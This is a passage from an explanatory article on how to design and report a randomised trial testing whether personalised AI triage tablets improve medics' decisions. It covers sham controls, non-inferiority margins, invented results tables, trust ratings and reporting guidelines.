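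They should also ask her about some cases twice. If she gives the same answer 80% of the time, even a tablet that always knew her underlying preference would match a single answer only about 89% of the time. (This assumes two options and independent slips.)

Later outcomes are therefore the best check on the medic's estimates, and her considered judgement is the best check on whether a decision reflects her priorities. A panel is most useful when there are no records, or to check that a competent medic could make the same choice. The researchers should report these scores separately from harm, because a tablet could reflect a medic's values better but miss more emergencies.

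### Running the trial

The participants should be working medics from several units, with varied experience. They attend eight weekly exercises, each with about 20 casualties. In the first two, everyone answers before and after seeing generic advice. Their answers provide an unaided score and the data for fitting. The researchers then randomly assign medics to groups, keeping the groups similar in unaided skill. The medics spend the next two exercises getting used to their assigned tablet, or to working without one. Only the last four exercises count towards the results.

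The settling-in period matters because trust changes with use. The National Academies describe trust as developing over repeated interactions, and Vasey and colleagues say researchers need to understand how it develops to decide when a comparative trial should start collecting data. A pilot can show whether two exercises are enough. The researchers should still report harm during this period, because a tablet may be dangerous while people are getting used to it.

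Medics with the personalised and sham tablets don't know which they have, and neither do the instructors or the people scoring the decisions. At the end, the researchers ask these medics to guess which tablet they had. If most of the sham group realised that their tablet wasn't fitted to them, the sham did not equalise expectations.

Before the first exercise, the researchers publish their claim, harm weights, exclusion rules and planned statistical analysis. They also give a sealed copy of the test casualties to someone independent. This preregistration prevents them from later choosing whichever outcome or group of medics looks best.

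Their statistical model should recognise that a medic's decisions are related:

harm from one decision = average + effect of the tablet + effect of the session + medic's usual level + casualty's difficulty + chance

The term for the medic's usual level accounts for repeated decisions by the same person. The term for the casualty's difficulty is needed because every medic sees the same casualties, and a few of these might otherwise determine the result. The main analysis keeps medics in their assigned group even if they switch the tablet off, because a tablet can fail by discouraging people from using it.

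### Showing that performance is no worse

A personalised tablet might be worth having even if it doesn't improve triage, perhaps because it makes the work less tiring. The developer would then need to show that triage with it is not meaningfully worse than with the generic one. Researchers call this non-inferiority, and they have to decide in advance on the margin, which is the limit on how much worse the results can be.

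Suppose earlier studies suggest that the generic tablet prevents 14 points of harm per 100 casualties compared with no tablet. A margin of 14 would be far too large, because the personalised tablet could lose the entire benefit and still pass. With a margin of 6, it would have to keep more than half of it. Clinicians and patients should help to set the margin, because it is the amount of extra harm people would accept in return for the other advantages.

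The tablet passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra harm lies below the margin. An interval from −10 to 10 would fail, because it doesn't rule out a loss of more than 6 points.

Poor compliance can make a tablet seem safer than it is. If half of each group never looks at the screen, the groups will get similar results even if one tablet gives terrible advice. The researchers should therefore repeat the non-inferiority test with only the medics who used their tablet as intended, and be suspicious if the two results disagree.

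### Two invented results

In the first invented trial, trust rises and performance does not. Harm is per 100 casualties and excludes the planted errors.

| Arm | Trust (1–7) | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary urgent places | Harm | Planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic alone | – | 4 | 14 | 50 | – |
| Tablet alone | – | 2 | 8 | 26 | – |
| Generic | 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 40% |
| Sham | 5.2 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 49% |
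| Personalised | 5.3 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 51% |

Compared with the generic tablet, the personalised one scored 0.7 points higher on trust and the sham scored 0.6 points higher. Most of the increase therefore came from something other than a good fit, probably the description.

The estimated difference in harm between the personalised and generic tablets is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.5 to 5.5. (This assumes 150 medics per group, 80 scored casualties each and a design effect of 2.) The developer can say that the personalised tablet narrowly passed the non-inferiority test with a margin of 6, but not that personalisation improved triage or made no difference.

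The last column shows that medics with the personalised tablet accepted more of the dangerous advice. This is a reason for caution, and it would matter more if a future version of the model gave such advice more often.

In the second invented trial, both trust and performance improve.

| Arm | Trust (1–7) | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary urgent places | Harm | Planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
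| Medic alone | – | 4 | 14 | 50 | – |
| Tablet alone | – | 2 | 8 | 26 | – |
| Generic | 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 40% |
| Sham | 5.1 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 48% |
| Personalised | 5.4 | 2 | 7 | 25 | 28% |

The personalised tablet reduced harm by 11 points compared with the generic one (interval about 6 to 16) and by 12 compared with the sham (about 7 to 17). Medics using it also accepted fewer planted errors. This would be good evidence that personalisation improves joint performance, but not that the team has synergy, because the team's score of 25 is too close to the tablet's own score of 26.

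The trust ratings for the personalised tablet are almost identical in the two trials, 5.3 and 5.4, so someone who saw only the questionnaires could not tell which tablet prevented harm.

### What the questionnaires are for

Trust ratings belong in this trial as a secondary outcome. They can help explain a result and may point to problems the harm score misses.

To test whether the personalised tablet works because medics trust it more, researchers usually check whether its effect on harm shrinks once the statistical model accounts for trust. But a medic may trust the tablet more because it has already helped her, so trust could be a result of the improvement. Measuring trust before the scored exercises helps, though it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The sham arm provides a better test. In the second trial, it raised trust by 0.5 points without reducing harm, so higher trust can't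 be the whole explanation.

A sharp drop in one medic's ratings may mean she is about to stop using the tablet, so somebody should ask her why the ratings fell. If a group's trust rises and it accepts more planted errors, its members are probably overconfident. The researchers should decide in advance what change in ratings would prompt an interview or extra training.

DECIDE-AI, the main guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI, doesn't ask for trust ratings. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. The experts recognised that trust affects how much influence a system has, but left it out because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. Vasey and colleagues say trust needs more research and that it wasn't omitted for lack of interest. The guideline instead asks researchers to report how often users agree with the system, why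 they depart from its advice, and when they change their minds because of it.

### Reporting what the medics used

*CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting how many participants received the intended intervention and whether researchers delivered it as planned. For this trial, reporting delivery includes reporting how much the tablets differed. If the personalised and generic versions showed the same thing for 95% of casualties, a result of no difference would provide little evidence about personalisation.

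Under a 2020 extension called CONSORT-AI, trial reports should include details specific to AI, such as the version of the algorithm, how people handled its inputs and outputs, and what errors it made. Compliance was poor in the 74 reports of medical trials that Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. Only 23% fully reported the version and 36.5% the analysis of errors. They counted an item as fully reported only if it met every part of the requirement, so some of the other reports gave partial information.

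Even a precise version number may not be enough to repeat a trial. CONSORT-AI's reporting items don't include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases 250 times each at several temperatures. When the cases included physical examination findings, its leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% of the time at the highest.

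Personalisation makes this harder still, because each of the 150 medics has a different version of the tablet. The researchers should publish the procedure for fitting the tablet to each medic and report how widely the resulting settings varied. They should also store each medic's settings after every session, so that someone can later find out why a tablet gave a particular piece of advice.

Studies also commonly underreport human factors, as *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* found in studies of AI for that eye disease. Completing a reporting checklist wouldn't fix a badly designed trial, and Vasey and colleagues say that following their guideline isn't a sign of sound methods.

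### Time, cost and new models

Such a trial would be expensive. With four groups of 150 medics and eight exercises each, it needs 4,800 individual sessions, or 3,600 without the medic-alone group. Building the exercises into training that medics already have to do would reduce the cost, but only a tablet with a good chance of success would justify the effort. The solution is to gather evidence in stages, roughly following the path that Vasey and colleagues describe for clinical AI:

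1. In simulation, developers run the tablet on recorded casualties with simulated medics and drop versions that fail.
2. In shadow use, the tablet assesses real casualties but nobody sees its advice. Researchers learn how often it is wrong in the field, though not how medics would respond.
3. In a small exercise, perhaps 20 medics use the tablet. Developers fix faults between sessions, and researchers see how long medics take to learn it.
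4. The full trial compares the finished versions.
5. In limited field use, a few units adopt the tablet while researchers monitor errors.

Passing an early stage justifies moving to the next one but doesn't make it unnecessary. The Department of Defense says that simulations are not yet ready to test AI under real mission conditions. For the last stage, it recommends fielding systems in phases and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

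An adaptive trial can also save time by letting the researchers stop halfway if the personalised tablet has almost no chance of beating the generic one. They have to write the stopping rules in advance, because testing the data at the 5% level both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%.

A more serious objection is that the model may be obsolete before the trial ends. Ko and colleagues note that companies often update commercial models without publicly recording the changes. The researchers should therefore use a fixed copy of the model throughout the trial. Because adaptation is part of what the trial tests, the personalised tablet can keep learning about its user as long as the rules for learning stay the same. Vasey and colleagues report that changing an AI during a comparative trial is questionable unless the protocol provides for it, and that some experts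 consider it impermissible.

Updating the model after the trial raises new questions, though the result still has value. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that a changed model may need validating again, depending on the change, and that test teams and equipment must remain available after fielding. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as autonomous systems become more capable.

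How much to retest should depend on what has changed. Researchers can first run the old and new models on a secret set of casualty cases. If both models give the same advice in nearly every case and the new one makes no new kinds of dangerous mistake, a small exercise may be enough. If the update changes how the tablet adapts to people, the original trial is much weaker evidence, and researchers need to repeat the comparison with the generic and sham versions.

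Testing the same fitting procedure with two different models would also help. If it reduces harm with both, it is more likely to work with a third. But a better model might make fewer errors for personalisation to prevent, so the benefit could shrink even if the procedure still works as intended. An army could track this by continuing to assign the generic version at random in some routine training exercises, which would give it a new comparison after every update.
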